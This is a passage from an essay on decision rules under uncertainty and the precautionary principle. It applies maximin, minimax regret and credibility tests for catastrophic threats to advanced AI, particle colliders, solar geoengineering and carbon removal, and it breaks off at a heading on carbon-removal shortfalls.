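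His conclusion becomes hard to accept if the lake matters more. Minimax regret favours the treatment whenever the death of the lake is more than twice as bad as the side effects. Maximin never favours it, even if the death of the lake scores −1,000,000, because a failed treatment is always slightly worse than no treatment. The same reasoning would rule out any safeguard that has drawbacks and might not work. Chisholm and Clarke see it as an advantage of minimax regret that it can recommend an unproven safeguard when the possible damage is large enough.

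### When the worst case should decide

The best-known objection to maximin comes from Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* He imagines a New Yorker with two job offers. One is for a tedious, badly paid job in New York. The other is for an interesting, well-paid job in Chicago, but taking it would mean flying there, and the plane might crash. Someone who followed maximin would take the New York job, however small the chance of a crash.

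Harsanyi was criticising the philosopher John Rawls, who had argued that people would use maximin to choose principles of justice if they did not know their own place in society. Rawls thought the rule reasonable only in special circumstances. Stephen Gardiner's *A core precautionary principle* (2006) built on those restrictions and arrived at four conditions, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists. Harsanyi's traveller fails at least two of them, because airlines have good accident statistics and she cares a great deal about the better job. The conditions are harder to apply to a transformative technology such as advanced AI.

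Gardiner's first condition is that people have no probabilities for the outcomes, or only very insecure ones. Advanced AI probably meets it. *Dealing with Technological Uncertainty* holds that probabilities are always unavailable for future technologies with a basic structure unlike anything already in use. Cass Sunstein observes in *‘We simply do not know’* that some people believe AI poses a risk of catastrophe, including human extinction, that is uncertain in this sense. But a rough range of probabilities is sometimes enough to choose a policy. With Disaster at −1,000, all estimates from 5 to 50 per cent favour sceptical policy, and all those from 0.1 to 2 per cent favour optimistic policy. A government needs another rule only if its range includes 3.6 per cent, the point at which the favoured policy changes.

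Using maximin also requires that the options it rejects have unacceptable outcomes and that the minimum it guarantees be acceptable. Human extinction is unacceptable. The guaranteed minimum is roughly life as it is now, which many people would accept, though someone with a fatal disease that the technology might have cured would not. Gardiner also requires a realistic threat, which excludes disasters that are merely imaginable.

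The remaining condition, that people care relatively little about what they could gain above the guaranteed minimum, is the most problematic. Gardiner's everyday example is insurance, where a buyer gives up a small premium to avoid ruin. Like the job in Chicago, a technology that could change living conditions as much as industrialisation did fails this condition, almost by definition, because its potential gains matter a great deal to people.

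The encyclopedia also reports Jonathan Aldred's way of rescuing the condition, which is to say that gains matter "relatively little" if the worst outcome is so bad that no gain could outweigh it. Extinction may be such an outcome. However, people accept small risks of death for quite ordinary gains, as the traveller does, so anyone who accepts this reading has to explain why humanity should never do the same. Aldred's reading also makes the condition nearly the same as the requirement that the worst outcome be unacceptable, so the size of the gains hardly matters. Another possibility is that caution only postpones the gains. If people could still have most of them later, they would give up much less by waiting.

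Defenders of maximin can point out that the traveller risks only her own life. Catriona McKinnon's argument about climate change, also in the encyclopedia, concerns risks that people impose on their descendants. She compares the worst result of precaution, which she calls "Unnecessary Expenditure", with the worst result of neglecting it, "Methane Nightmare", in which survival on Earth becomes very difficult. If justice includes future generations and requires making the worst-off people as well off as possible, the living should accept the wasted money. They also should not impose on future people conditions that they themselves could not agree to.

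McKinnon's argument is persuasive when caution costs comfortable people money, but less so when caution leaves the sick and the poor without a technology, since they may be among the worst off themselves. Sunstein, in *Maximin*, thinks the maximin rule is generally a bad one for regulators because it is likely to reduce well-being. He makes an exception where the worst cases are very bad and not improbable, but in those cases ordinary cost-benefit analysis may well give the same answer.

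### Assuming equal odds

Greg Bognar thinks maximin is unnecessary. According to the encyclopedia, he compares Gardiner's principle with a simpler method, which treats the possibilities as equally likely when there is no evidence either way and then selects the option with the highest expected value. He argues that this method gives the same answer wherever Gardiner's conditions hold and also works in many other cases.

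If the two columns are treated as equally likely, the original numbers give the sceptical policy an expected value of 70 and the optimistic policy 50. Cutting Good to 1 lowers the sceptical policy to 40.5 and leaves the optimistic policy at 50. Minimax regret leads to the same choice in both cases, as it will in any table with two policies and two columns.

The usual reply is that equal odds are falsely precise, an instance of Hansson's tuxedo fallacy. The dying lake shows how arbitrary the result can be. If each of the three scientific opinions has a probability of one third, the treatment is worth −9 on average and doing nothing is worth −8, so people should leave the lake alone. But two of the opinions agree that the treatment makes no difference to the lake. If "it works" and "it makes no difference" each have a probability of one half, the treatment comes out ahead by 1 point, even though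 nobody has learned anything new about the lake.

Hansson wants people to rely more on the long-standing engineering practice of building in safety margins and several barriers to protect against failures whose probability they can't calculate. He still considers probability estimates one useful tool among others. His complaint is a good one against putting q at exactly one half, but it has less force against claiming only that q is above 3.6 per cent, since a person can reasonably believe that without being able to give a figure for q.

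Some positions fall between maximin and plain expected value. Bognar (2011), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Climate Change Policy?*, argues that a better basis for precaution is prioritarianism, the moral view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. A crude way to apply this to the table is to replace each outcome's score with its square root. The threshold for sceptical policy then falls from 33 to about 20 per cent. If Good is cut to 1, the threshold rises to about 50 per cent, so this method gives extra weight to disaster without ignoring the drawbacks of caution.

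*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) likewise considers principles that give the worst case extra weight, but not all the weight. It bases them on a wish to avoid risk rather than a dislike of unknown odds. If that is right, people may have reason to be cautious even when they know the probabilities. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) rejects the search for one central rule and uses examples from navigation to describe precaution as a set of different practices.

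### Who chose the rows and columns?

In *Techno-Optimism*, Danaher defends the optimists' position more carefully than Simon did. He defines techno-optimism as the view that technology plays a key role in ensuring that good prevails over bad. He rejects the strong version, that technology is certain to achieve this by itself, because nobody can reliably predict inventions more than a few years ahead. But he adds that the lack of reliable probabilities is as much a problem for pessimists.

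That is fair, but it doesn't justify optimistic policy. Costanza and colleagues' argument depends on how much worse one mistake would be than the other, and they never claimed that the sceptics were more likely to be right.

Danaher has another argument that is a stronger objection to the table. The probability that the sceptics are right may depend on the policy, because whether technology turns out well depends partly on what people do, and people are more likely to make the effort if they believe they can succeed. Suppose the probability is 40 per cent to begin with. With Disaster at 0, optimistic policy is worth 60 and sceptical policy 68. If people's efforts under optimistic policy reduce the probability to 25 per cent, optimistic policy is worth 75 and becomes the better choice. With Disaster at −1,000, however, their efforts would have to reduce the probability to below 3 per cent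 for optimistic policy to be the better choice.

The evidence for such large effects is thin. Danaher cites studies in which patients with HIV or breast cancer tended to do better if they believed they could influence their health. But patients can change their own habits, while no single person decides what humanity does. Some of the patients may also have been hopeful because they were already doing well. Danaher makes his optimism conditional on good institutions. He points out that markets select profitable ideas and democracies select popular ones, and that neither specifically selects technologies that do more good than harm.

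A government that took this advice would develop technology and build institutions to steer it, which doesn't clearly match either policy in the table. Costanza and colleagues also want sceptical policy to encourage new technology, so the two sides may be closer than their labels make them seem. Suppose a policy of developing technology in cautious steps would be worth 80 if the optimists are right and 70 if the sceptics are. Maximin and minimax regret would both favour it over the original two policies, and so would expected value for any q between about 22 and 67 per cent.

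Adding a policy that nobody wants can change which policy minimax regret favours. For example, a reckless crash programme might be worth 150 if the optimists are right and −1,000 if the sceptics are. No rule discussed here would favour it at even odds, but including it raises the best possible result in the optimists' world. The largest regret under sceptical policy therefore rises from 40 to 90, while the largest under optimistic policy stays at 80. Minimax regret now favours optimistic policy, although the two original policies have the same payoffs as before. Anyone who can put options on the agenda can exploit this to change which policy the rule favours.

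Real governments may not have clear options to put in the rows. Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter (2024), in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*, criticise the philosopher Henry Shue for applying Rawls's reasoning to climate policy. Rawls could stipulate one decision-maker and two well-defined alternatives because he was describing a thought experiment. A government that chooses ambitious emissions cuts might lose the next election to a party that opposes any cuts, or drive polluting industries into countries with weaker rules. "Ambitious policy" could then lead to many outcomes, some of them bad, and the single label Good would hide them.

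In the table, sceptical policy scores higher in the sceptics' world than in the optimists' world, even though nature provides less there. This is probably because Good already includes some disappointment about lost growth, so calculating regret from these scores counts that disappointment twice. If sceptical policy scores 60 in both worlds, expected value favours it only when q is above 40 per cent, rather than 33 per cent. Maximin and minimax regret still favour it.

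The choice of which possibilities to include matters more. Quiggin (2004), in *The precautionary principle and the theory of choice under uncertainty*, argues that every formal model omits something, and that the omissions generally make its estimates too optimistic. The less people understand a problem, the larger this error is, so they will tend to favour the options they understand least. He points to the long record of investment projects whose planners overestimated the returns. Those planners often wanted their projects approved, so the record may overstate the errors of honest analysts, but developers of a new technology face the same temptation.

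*Climate Change* describes a related argument by Grant and Quiggin, who treat precaution as a rule of thumb for choosing between a well-understood option and one whose results depend heavily on "unknown unknowns". The rule suits a country deciding whether to add a new chemical to a stable food supply. It is less helpful if the cautious option also has unknown dangers.

We could add those dangers as a third column. Suppose a pandemic is coming that only advanced technology could stop, so that sceptical policy also leads to an outcome of 0. Maximin no longer favours either of the original policies. If the pandemic would be slightly worse than the disaster the sceptics fear, maximin favours optimistic policy. Unless a threat must pass some test before it counts, anyone can reverse the result by adding a column with a bad enough disaster under the policy they dislike.

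## How credible a threat must be

The best-known objection to strong precaution starts from the fact that almost any policy could conceivably lead to disaster. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) considers a principle that calls for regulation of any possible danger to people or nature, however speculative the evidence and however high the cost. He argues that this principle "leads in no direction at all", because both regulating and doing nothing can create risks, and so it forbids every option.

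Sunstein gives the example of a proposal to lower the American limit for arsenic in drinking water from 50 parts per billion to 10. The change would have cost over $200 million a year and might have saved as few as five lives a year or more than a hundred. He argues that large costs can themselves damage people's health, so a strong precautionary principle would count against both limits.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist Alan Randall replies that the objection makes two unstated assumptions. The first is that any risk at all triggers the principle. But most versions require a severe threat, and if only catastrophes count, officials can set the arsenic limit by weighing money against lives as usual. The second is that the risks of regulating and of not regulating are about equal. Against this, the encyclopedia cites the European Environment Agency's case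 studies, in which failing to regulate did great harm. But the agency was collecting lessons from ignored warnings, so its cases can't show how often the risks are so unequal.

### Reflecting sunlight

Randall's reply works less well when both using a technology and forgoing it could lead to catastrophe, as with proposals to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. Aircraft would release sulphur dioxide in the stratosphere, where it would form droplets that send a little sunlight back into space. The eruption of Mount Pinatubo in 1991 cooled the world in the same way, by about half a degree Celsius for a year or so.

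The droplets fall out within a year or two, so governments would have to continue the flights for as long as they wanted the cooling. If a war or an economic collapse stopped the flights after several decades, most of the warming they had held back could return within ten or twenty years, leaving farmers and ecosystems little time to adapt. The flights might also weaken the monsoon rains that much of Asia depends on. But if governments refuse to fly, the planet will keep warming while emissions continue, which could cause widespread crop failure and heat that people cannot survive outdoors. Climate scientists take both dangers seriously. A principle that forbids anything with a plausible path to catastrophe would therefore forbid both flying and refusing to fly.

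Sunstein thinks strong precaution seems usable only because people overlook some risks. They mind losses more than forgone gains and tend to believe that nature is benign, so they will worry more about a monsoon that the flights disrupted than about deaths that the flights could have prevented.

### Fitting the remedy to the evidence

Randall's own principle says that officials should use a remedy stronger than R when evidence better than E shows that an activity poses a threat worse than T, where all three levels are adjustable. The threat combines the size of the harm with its likelihood, and the remedy can be anything from preventing the harm to helping people adapt to it. A good remedy also produces evidence, and the more officials expect to learn from it, the less evidence they need before using it.

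For sunlight reflection, a government might decide that the present evidence justifies pausing large-scale flights while allowing small experiments, but require much stronger evidence for a permanent ban or a full programme. Sunstein recommends a similar progression for weak versions of precaution, from research to public disclosure of the risk to controls. These intermediate options remove much of the paralysis, because officials no longer have to choose between approving a technology and banning it. But Randall's scheme doesn't supply values for E, T and R, so two governments could both follow it and reach opposite decisions.

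Daniel Steel requires that the precautionary principle never rule out the precaution it recommends, and he offers a procedure for setting the standard of evidence. The user chooses a safety target and treats any failure to meet it as the harm. The user then picks the least demanding standard of evidence at which the principle can be applied consistently, and takes the cheapest precaution it allows.

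Suppose the target is to avoid any disaster that would kill a hundred million people. If describing how such a disaster could happen is enough evidence, both the flights and refusing them fail. If the standard is a mechanism that climate scientists find plausible, both still fail, but a policy of rapid emissions cuts may pass, and someone using Steel's procedure can stop there. If the planet had already warmed too much for cuts to meet the target, no precaution would pass, and she would have to demand stronger evidence because she had run out of safe options, even though the danger had not become any less likely. The procedure keeps the principle consistent, but consistency alone cannot show which threats are credible.

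Some writers have proposed separate principles for catastrophes. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2006) supports precautions against the worst case when a catastrophe is possible, partly because people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses and because politicians put off precautions that have immediate costs and much later benefits. He also relies on the distinction between known and unknown probabilities.

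The philosopher Lauren Hartzell-Nichols uses the same name for her own principle. Its eight conditions define a catastrophe, set out how much people must know before they act, and specify what makes a precaution appropriate. In *Precaution and Solar Radiation Management* (2012), she argues that a measure that itself threatens catastrophe cannot be an appropriate precaution against another catastrophe. She considers research into reflecting sunlight appropriate only if it can show whether some form of the technology could be used without threatening catastrophe.

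Her rule gives a clear answer, but it could be a bad one. Suppose the flights would reduce the total chance of catastrophe from 20 per cent to 2, and nothing else would reduce it as much. The rule would still exclude them, leaving people with a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe.

### Can precaution allow trade-offs?

The philosopher Martin Peterson thinks the trouble goes deeper than any particular wording. Peterson (2006), in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, argues that no version of the principle can reasonably guide decisions that may have fatal outcomes. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, sets out the four premises of his more general proof:

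- Precaution: if one act is sufficiently more likely than another to have a fatal outcome, people should prefer the other. The two fatal outcomes must be equally bad, and neither may be negligibly unlikely.
- The Archimedean condition: if a good outcome becomes less likely relative to a less good one, some reduction in the chance of a fatal outcome exactly makes up for it.
- Dominance: if one act turns out at least as well as another whatever happens, people do not prefer the other.
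- Total order: people can rank all the acts, and their rankings are consistent.

Peterson proves that these cannot all be true. An example that Boyer-Kassem adapts from Steel shows where they conflict. In the example, only the outcome scored −10 is fatal.

| | +10 | +5 | −5 | −10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First act | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Second act | 15% | 35% | 35% | 15% |

The second act is less likely than the first to have either the best outcome or the fatal one. Both acts have an expected value of zero, so someone who weighs gains against losses may find them equally good, as the Archimedean condition allows. But the fatal outcome is 10 percentage points more likely under the first act. If that difference is large enough, the precautionary premise requires people to prefer the second act, so they cannot also find the two equally good.

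Boyer-Kassem first replies that the proof assumes too much knowledge. Peterson doesn't need numerical probabilities, but three of his premises involve comparing the possible outcomes, so the decision-maker must have a full list of them. Many writers think precaution matters most when nobody has such a list, as with chlorofluorocarbons before anyone suspected that they damaged the ozone layer. Boyer-Kassem also rejects the Archimedean condition, because people who treat some outcomes as catastrophic may deny that ordinary benefits can ever make up for them. Finally, he objects to Peterson's precautionary premise, under which only the most likely fatal outcome of each act counts. An act with one fatal outcome at 10 per cent would rank below an act with ten separate fatal outcomes at 2 per cent each, although the second act is twice as likely to kill.

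Peterson (2017), in *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, maintains that he can answer every objection. Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, strengthens the proof of incoherence. His version drops the assumptions of dominance and total order, and it allows for options that people cannot compare. It needs only a precautionary premise much like Peterson's and at least one exception to that premise. An exception is a pair of options where the one more likely to cause a catastrophe is still acceptable. Stewart also doubts that anyone could usefully apply precaution without some list of outcomes, though the list may be vague and provisional.

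In this form the contradiction is almost obvious, because a rule that never accepts a higher chance of catastrophe conflicts with accepting one even once. Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, likewise takes his results to illustrate how hard it is to combine precaution with any trade-off between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods. The proofs do not refute precaution in general, but they mean that its defenders must either make it an absolute veto or admit that a large enough benefit sometimes justifies a somewhat higher risk.

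Stewart suggests using both kinds of reasoning in sequence. People first keep only the options that are best on at least one reasonable estimate of the probabilities, then use a precautionary rule to choose among them. For example, with Disaster valued at −1,000, optimistic policy is better below a probability of 3.6 per cent and sceptical policy is better above it. If reasonable estimates run from 0.1 to 10 per cent, both policies pass the first step, and maximin then selects sceptical policy. If they run only from 0.1 to 2 per cent, only optimistic policy passes, so the precautionary rule is not needed.

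### Losses without limit

No trade-off is possible if the expected loss is infinite. The economist Martin Weitzman reached such a result for climate change in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). Suppose each further step of warming triples the loss. If each step is a quarter as likely as the one before, it adds three quarters as much to the expected loss, and the total is finite. If each step is half as likely, it adds one and a half times as much, and the total grows without limit.

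Economists call a distribution fat-tailed if extreme outcomes become rarer only slowly. Weitzman argued that people cannot rule out a fat tail for climate damage, because a limited record contains little information about rare, extreme events. He also made the standard assumption that an extra dollar matters more the poorer people are, with no upper limit as their consumption approaches zero. Together, these two claims imply that people today should pay almost any price to protect consumption in the worst futures. Weitzman did not recommend this. He capped how bad the collapse of civilisation could be, and pointed out that a cost-benefit analysis then depends heavily on where the analyst sets the cap.

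William Nordhaus replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the result holds only if the tail is fat enough and the harm grows without limit as consumption falls towards zero. The second assumption also implies that people should give up nearly everything to remove a minute chance that an asteroid will wipe out humanity, which nobody does. In Nordhaus's own model of the climate and the economy, a catastrophe occurred only if the climate was very sensitive, the damage rose steeply, and governments did nothing as the evidence came in.

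Nordhaus is right that the infinity comes from the assumptions, but rare extremes can also account for much of a finite expected loss. Suppose there is a 94 per cent chance of losing 1 per cent of world income, a 5 per cent chance of losing 10 per cent, and a 1 per cent chance of losing all of it. The expected loss is 2.44 per cent, and an analyst who left out the last possibility would underestimate it by about two fifths.

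Research can also lower the estimated probability of extreme outcomes. Weitzman worked with about a 5 per cent chance that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the planet by more than 7 degrees Celsius. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change put the threshold for the same probability at roughly 5 degrees. Weitzman's argument is a strong reason to study the worst cases, but it can't be used to work out in advance how likely they are.

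### Repeated exposure to ruin

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) argue in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* that the principle should apply only to "ruin", meaning harm that could spread through a whole system and never be undone, such as the extinction of humanity. Crossing the road is exempt because a pedestrian's death does not spread. They would require anyone proposing an action that might lead to ruin to show with near-certainty that it is safe, whatever its benefits.

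Their main argument is that a one-in-10,000 chance of ruin may look acceptable, but people who accept it once have the same reason to accept it again. The chance that ruin has occurred is about 10 per cent after 1,000 independent exposures, 63 per cent after 10,000 and 95 per cent after 30,000. In *Risky Business*, Read and Burnham compare this to jumping off a two-storey building, which will kill anyone who does it often enough.

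The arithmetic is correct if the risk stays the same each time. But if people learn from each exposure and halve the risk every time, a risk that starts at one in 10,000 never adds up to more than one in 5,000, however many exposures follow. A decision made only once does not lead to certain ruin either. The argument is therefore strongest against a general habit of accepting such risks.

Taleb and colleagues also argue that ruin is infinitely bad because it is permanent, so no finite benefit can outweigh any chance of it. Sunstein's objection applies again here, because refusing a technology also carries risk. Taleb and colleagues themselves note that mass extinctions have occurred at intervals of millions of years. If every option carries some chance of an infinite loss, every option has the same infinitely bad expected value. Choosing the option with the lowest total chance of ruin would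 avoid this problem, but it would sometimes favour a risky technology. Suppose the natural risk of ruin is one in a million a year, and a technology would halve it but add a single one-in-a-million risk now. Beyond two years, the total risk would be lower with the technology than without it.

Taleb and colleagues resist this kind of calculation because they distrust interventions meant to prevent harm, which they expect to have side effects. They would rather remove the cause of a threat than add something to counteract it, so in their view governments should cut emissions rather than alter the stratosphere. That is sensible advice while cuts can still be enough, but it doesn't help people decide what to do if cuts are not enough.

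Critics also dispute which technologies could cause ruin. Taleb and colleagues include genetically modified crops, because the plants can spread and cross-breed, but exclude small-scale nuclear power. In *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016), the US National Academies found no substantiated evidence that foods from these crops were riskier to human health than conventional ones. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024), Sunstein writes that both the crops and nuclear power now look "badly out of date" as examples for worst-case reasoning. Taleb and colleagues would answer that surviving several rounds of Russian roulette does not make the game safe. But they accept only a very long history as evidence of safety, which no new technology can have.

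### When the safety argument is wrong

Even a careful calculation can give too low a figure. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a report putting the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion gives the chance only if its argument is sound. The full probability also includes the possibility of a flaw:

chance of catastrophe = (chance if the argument is sound × chance that it is sound) + (chance if it is flawed × chance that it is flawed).

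Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report contains a serious flaw, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it does. The possibility of a flaw then contributes one in a million to the overall chance of catastrophe, and the possibility that the report is sound contributes about one in a billion. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. If the harm would be a million times as large as the benefit, a regulator needs a probability below about one in a million. The reported figure is well below that threshold, but the corrected figure is slightly above it.

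Flaws in scientific work are not rare. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Scientists also make mistakes when they know the stakes are high. American physicists expected the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because their model had left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

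Ord and colleagues test their method on particle colliders, which some people feared might destroy the Earth. One analysis for a collider at Brookhaven, in New York state, used about 30 steps to put the chance of a particular disaster below two in a billion a year. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 per cent. After the collider had been running for five years, the physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom found a gap in the argument. The argument relied partly on the Earth's survival so far, but nobody would be left to observe a planet that had not survived. Tegmark and Bostrom's corrected estimate was lower, at less than one in a trillion a year.

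The correction depends heavily on how likely a catastrophe would be if the argument failed, and that is the number people know least about. With the same report and the same one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw, the results are:

| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Overall chance |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | About 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | About 1 in 500 million |

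*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) suggests a one-in-10 or one-in-100 chance that the safety assessment for the Large Hadron Collider was in error. The higher figure comes from a study that found flawed statistics in about a tenth of the results it checked in two leading journals. But the relevant figure is the chance of a flaw that changes the assessment's conclusion, and most of the flaws in the study were rounding or copying errors, which would seldom do that.

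Using several independent arguments reduces the risk that a conclusion of safety is wrong. The physicists who assessed the Geneva collider argued that any tiny black holes it made would evaporate. If they did not evaporate, they should keep an electric charge, which would make it easier for planets and stars to stop the ones cosmic rays produce naturally. If both arguments failed, any black hole able to consume the Earth quickly would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If three arguments each have an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of failing, the chance that all three fail is one in a billion. But if all three depend on the same theory, and that theory has a one-in-10,000 chance of being wrong, the chance that they all fail is at least one in 10,000.

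### Credible and merely imaginable threats

A threat can affect a decision only if there is some reason to think that one option makes it more likely than another. Every safety argument may be flawed, but that is no reason to avoid dropping a pencil, even though no one can prove that dropping it won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues argue that nobody knows of any mechanism by which it could. Without one, holding on to the pencil is just as likely to cause the disaster, so the two possibilities cancel out.

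Regulators often use a simpler test and ignore any risk below a fixed probability. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price objects that the worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, killing seven people, NASA's managers were aiming for a one-in-100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers put the actual risk at about one in 100. For AI that might threaten the whole species, Price suggests the accident rate of commercial aviation, about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk.

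This rule encourages exaggeration, because anyone can lower the credibility required by describing a bigger disaster. Philosophers call the extreme case Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger demands money and threatens a harm so vast that even a minute chance of it seems to justify paying. Price replies that people should rely on the expertise of those who raise a concern, and that the probabilities claimed for AI are far from tiny. The second point distinguishes AI from Pascal's mugging, but it doesn't help with other threats. The pencil test is a better reply to the mugger, since a victim who knows nothing about him has no more reason to expect disaster from refusing than from paying.

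David Resnik limits precaution to plausible threats and asks for scientific arguments that a threat is plausible. Such arguments might show that the threat fits with established knowledge, explains what people have observed, or resembles something that has already happened. He insists that plausible does not mean probable, and that people can accept a threat as plausible while thinking it almost impossible. Sunstein sees a puzzle for anyone who wants to screen out unrealistic threats while saying that the probabilities are unknown, because dismissing a threat as unrealistic amounts to giving it a very low probability.

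I think the puzzle is a real problem but not a decisive one, because a person can judge one threat to be much less likely than another without giving either a numerical probability.

 

In the mosquito case, evidence that local bats depend on the species would give the ministry a mechanism for harm, a claim it can check, and a reason to think that releasing the mosquitoes is more dangerous than refusing to. A claim that the altered gene might somehow jump to humans would need similar support before the ministry gave it any weight.

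Any test of a threat's credibility will miss some dangers. A lower threshold would not have helped with chlorofluorocarbons in 1960, because no one had yet thought that they might damage the ozone layer. Monitoring a new technology and introducing it in a few places first can protect people from harms nobody has imagined, provided the damage appears early and doesn't spread.

### Hoped-for benefits

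Officials who consider every imaginable danger but only proven benefits will refuse nearly every technology, while the reverse approach would lead them to approve almost anything. Sunstein describes a technology that would bring $2 billion a year at best and lose $10 million a year at worst, with unknown probabilities. Under maximin, officials would ban it to avoid a fairly small loss. He adds that eliminating the worst cases from AI would also mean giving up extraordinary gains in health, safety and income.

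Promised benefits should therefore face the same questions about mechanism and evidence as threats do. The correction for flawed arguments applies to them too. Suppose developers calculate that their technology is 99 per cent certain to work, but there is a one-in-ten chance that their argument is flawed, and a flawed argument would leave only a 20 per cent chance of success. The overall chance is

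0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.911,

or about 91 per cent. Allowing for error raises very low estimates and lowers very high ones, whichever side produced them.

A benefit that passes the credibility test may still count for less than a threat that passes it. The loss may be far larger than the gain, and the philosopher Stephen John argues that a government's duty not to harm people is stronger than its duty to do them good. That distinction matters less to a family living with malaria, whose child may die if the benefit is lost.

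Scientists expect droplets released from aircraft to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. The same physics leads them to expect rapid warming if the flights suddenly stop, which is one of the method's main dangers. A government that trusts this physics enough to start the flights has to take the danger of a sudden stop as seriously as the benefit.

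## Relying on an unproven technical fix in climate policy

Carbon removal, taking carbon dioxide out of the air and storing it, is already part of most plans for limiting global warming, while reflecting sunlight is still only a proposal. Yet many carbon removal methods barely exist outside small projects. Carbon removal is a technical fix, a hoped-for technology that would remove or repair a danger without limiting the activity that causes it. Relying on it lets people burn more coal, oil and gas now and plan to clean up later, but if it fails, they will have emitted too much and will have no way to take it back.

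### How removal entered the scenarios

Carbon dioxide stays in the air so long that warming depends mainly on total emissions to date, and much less on their timing. Climate scientists can therefore turn a temperature limit into a carbon budget, the total that people may still emit. *The trouble with negative emissions* (Anderson and Peters, 2016) puts the budget from 2016 at 600 to 1,200 billion tonnes for a likely chance of staying below 2°C. The world was then emitting about 40 billion tonnes a year.

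Suppose a planner in 2016 took the lower figure. If emissions fell in a straight line from 40 billion tonnes a year to zero over 30 years, they would total exactly 600 billion. If the planner assumed that people would later remove 500 billion tonnes, emissions could total 1,100 billion and take 55 years to reach zero. The second plan would meet the same temperature target as the first only if the removal happened.

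On the slower path, however, the world uses up the original budget after about 18 years, and everything it emits after that must later be removed. If engineers discovered in year 30 that removal would never work, the world would already have emitted about 870 billion tonnes. Stopping all emissions that day would still leave it some 270 billion tonnes over budget.

Researchers work out such paths, called scenarios, with integrated assessment models, which combine simplified versions of the economy, the energy system and the climate. They usually use the models to find the cheapest way to meet a target over the whole century. They often assume perfect knowledge of future technology, and they give less weight to later costs. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, spending $200 to remove a tonne in 50 years counts as only about $17 today, so any present cut that costs more than $17 a tonne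 looks more expensive than removing the tonne later.

Grant, Hawkes and colleagues (2021), in *Confronting mitigation deterrence in low-carbon scenarios*, observe that carbon removal often replaces emissions cuts in both the near and the long term, which makes the targets cheaper to meet. Lenzi (2018), in *The ethics of negative emissions*, cites a comparison in which excluding removal and limiting carbon capture required an extra 9.1 billion tonnes of cuts by 2030. He reports that removal was included in about 87 per cent of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's scenarios for 2°C and all of those for 1.5°C.

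Most of these scenarios relied heavily on growing trees or energy crops, which absorb carbon dioxide, then burning them in power stations and capturing the gas to bury underground. The crops would typically need one to two times the area of India, and in 2016 only one large demonstration plant existed. Anderson and Peters complained that policymakers, and even many academics, did not realise how much carbon removal the modellers had assumed.

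### What people have removed so far

Ten years later, nearly all removal still comes from forests. Smith, Grassi and colleagues (2026), in *Current levels of CDR*, give these estimates:

| Method | Removal per year |
|---|---|
| New and regrowing forests | 2,200 million tonnes (average for 2014–2023) |
| All engineered methods | 2.04 million tonnes (2025) |
| – Biochar, a charcoal that locks up the carbon in plants | 1.46 million tonnes |
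| – Energy from plants, with carbon capture | 0.51 million tonnes |
| – Direct air capture, which filters the gas from ordinary air | 0.0015 million tonnes |

The forest figure is a modelled estimate and probably too high, because the models leave out fires and droughts. It has been roughly level since the mid-2010s. The engineered methods grew by an average of 36 per cent a year from 2020 to 2025, but they remove only about a thousandth as much as forests do. Two-thirds of the biochar total is carbon that trees had absorbed in earlier years.

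Estimates based on a plant's nominal capacity can be far too high. An earlier edition of the same assessment put removal by direct air capture at 4,000 tonnes in 2023, on the assumption that the only working plant had run at full capacity. The revised figures imply that it removed fewer than 100 tonnes. The estimates also leave out emissions from building and running the projects. Counting these reduces direct air capture's net removal to between 23 and 90 per cent of the stated amount. One study of a plant that made fuel from crops and captured carbon found that the whole operation emitted 1.68 tonnes for every tonne it captured.

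*The State of Carbon Dioxide Removal* (Edwards, Geden and colleagues, 2026) compares this record with what climate targets would require. In the most ambitious scenarios for 1.5°C, removal reaches 8.75 billion tonnes a year by 2050, including about 3.5 billion from engineered methods. Governments have pledged 3.6 billion in total. Emission cuts still account for at least 80 per cent of the effort to reach net zero, when people remove as much carbon dioxide as they emit.

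In the same scenarios, engineered methods remove 70 million tonnes a year by 2030. At their recent growth rate, they would remove about 9.5 million. To reach 70 million, the amount removed would have to double every year. Forecasts based on company announcements have so far been too high. Those made in 2022 implied an eleven-fold increase by 2025, but removal only doubled, partly because local opposition in the American Midwest delayed a pipeline meant to serve 30 plants. According to Smith and colleagues, recent increases have reached only 20 per cent of projected capacity.

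### What a shortfall would do

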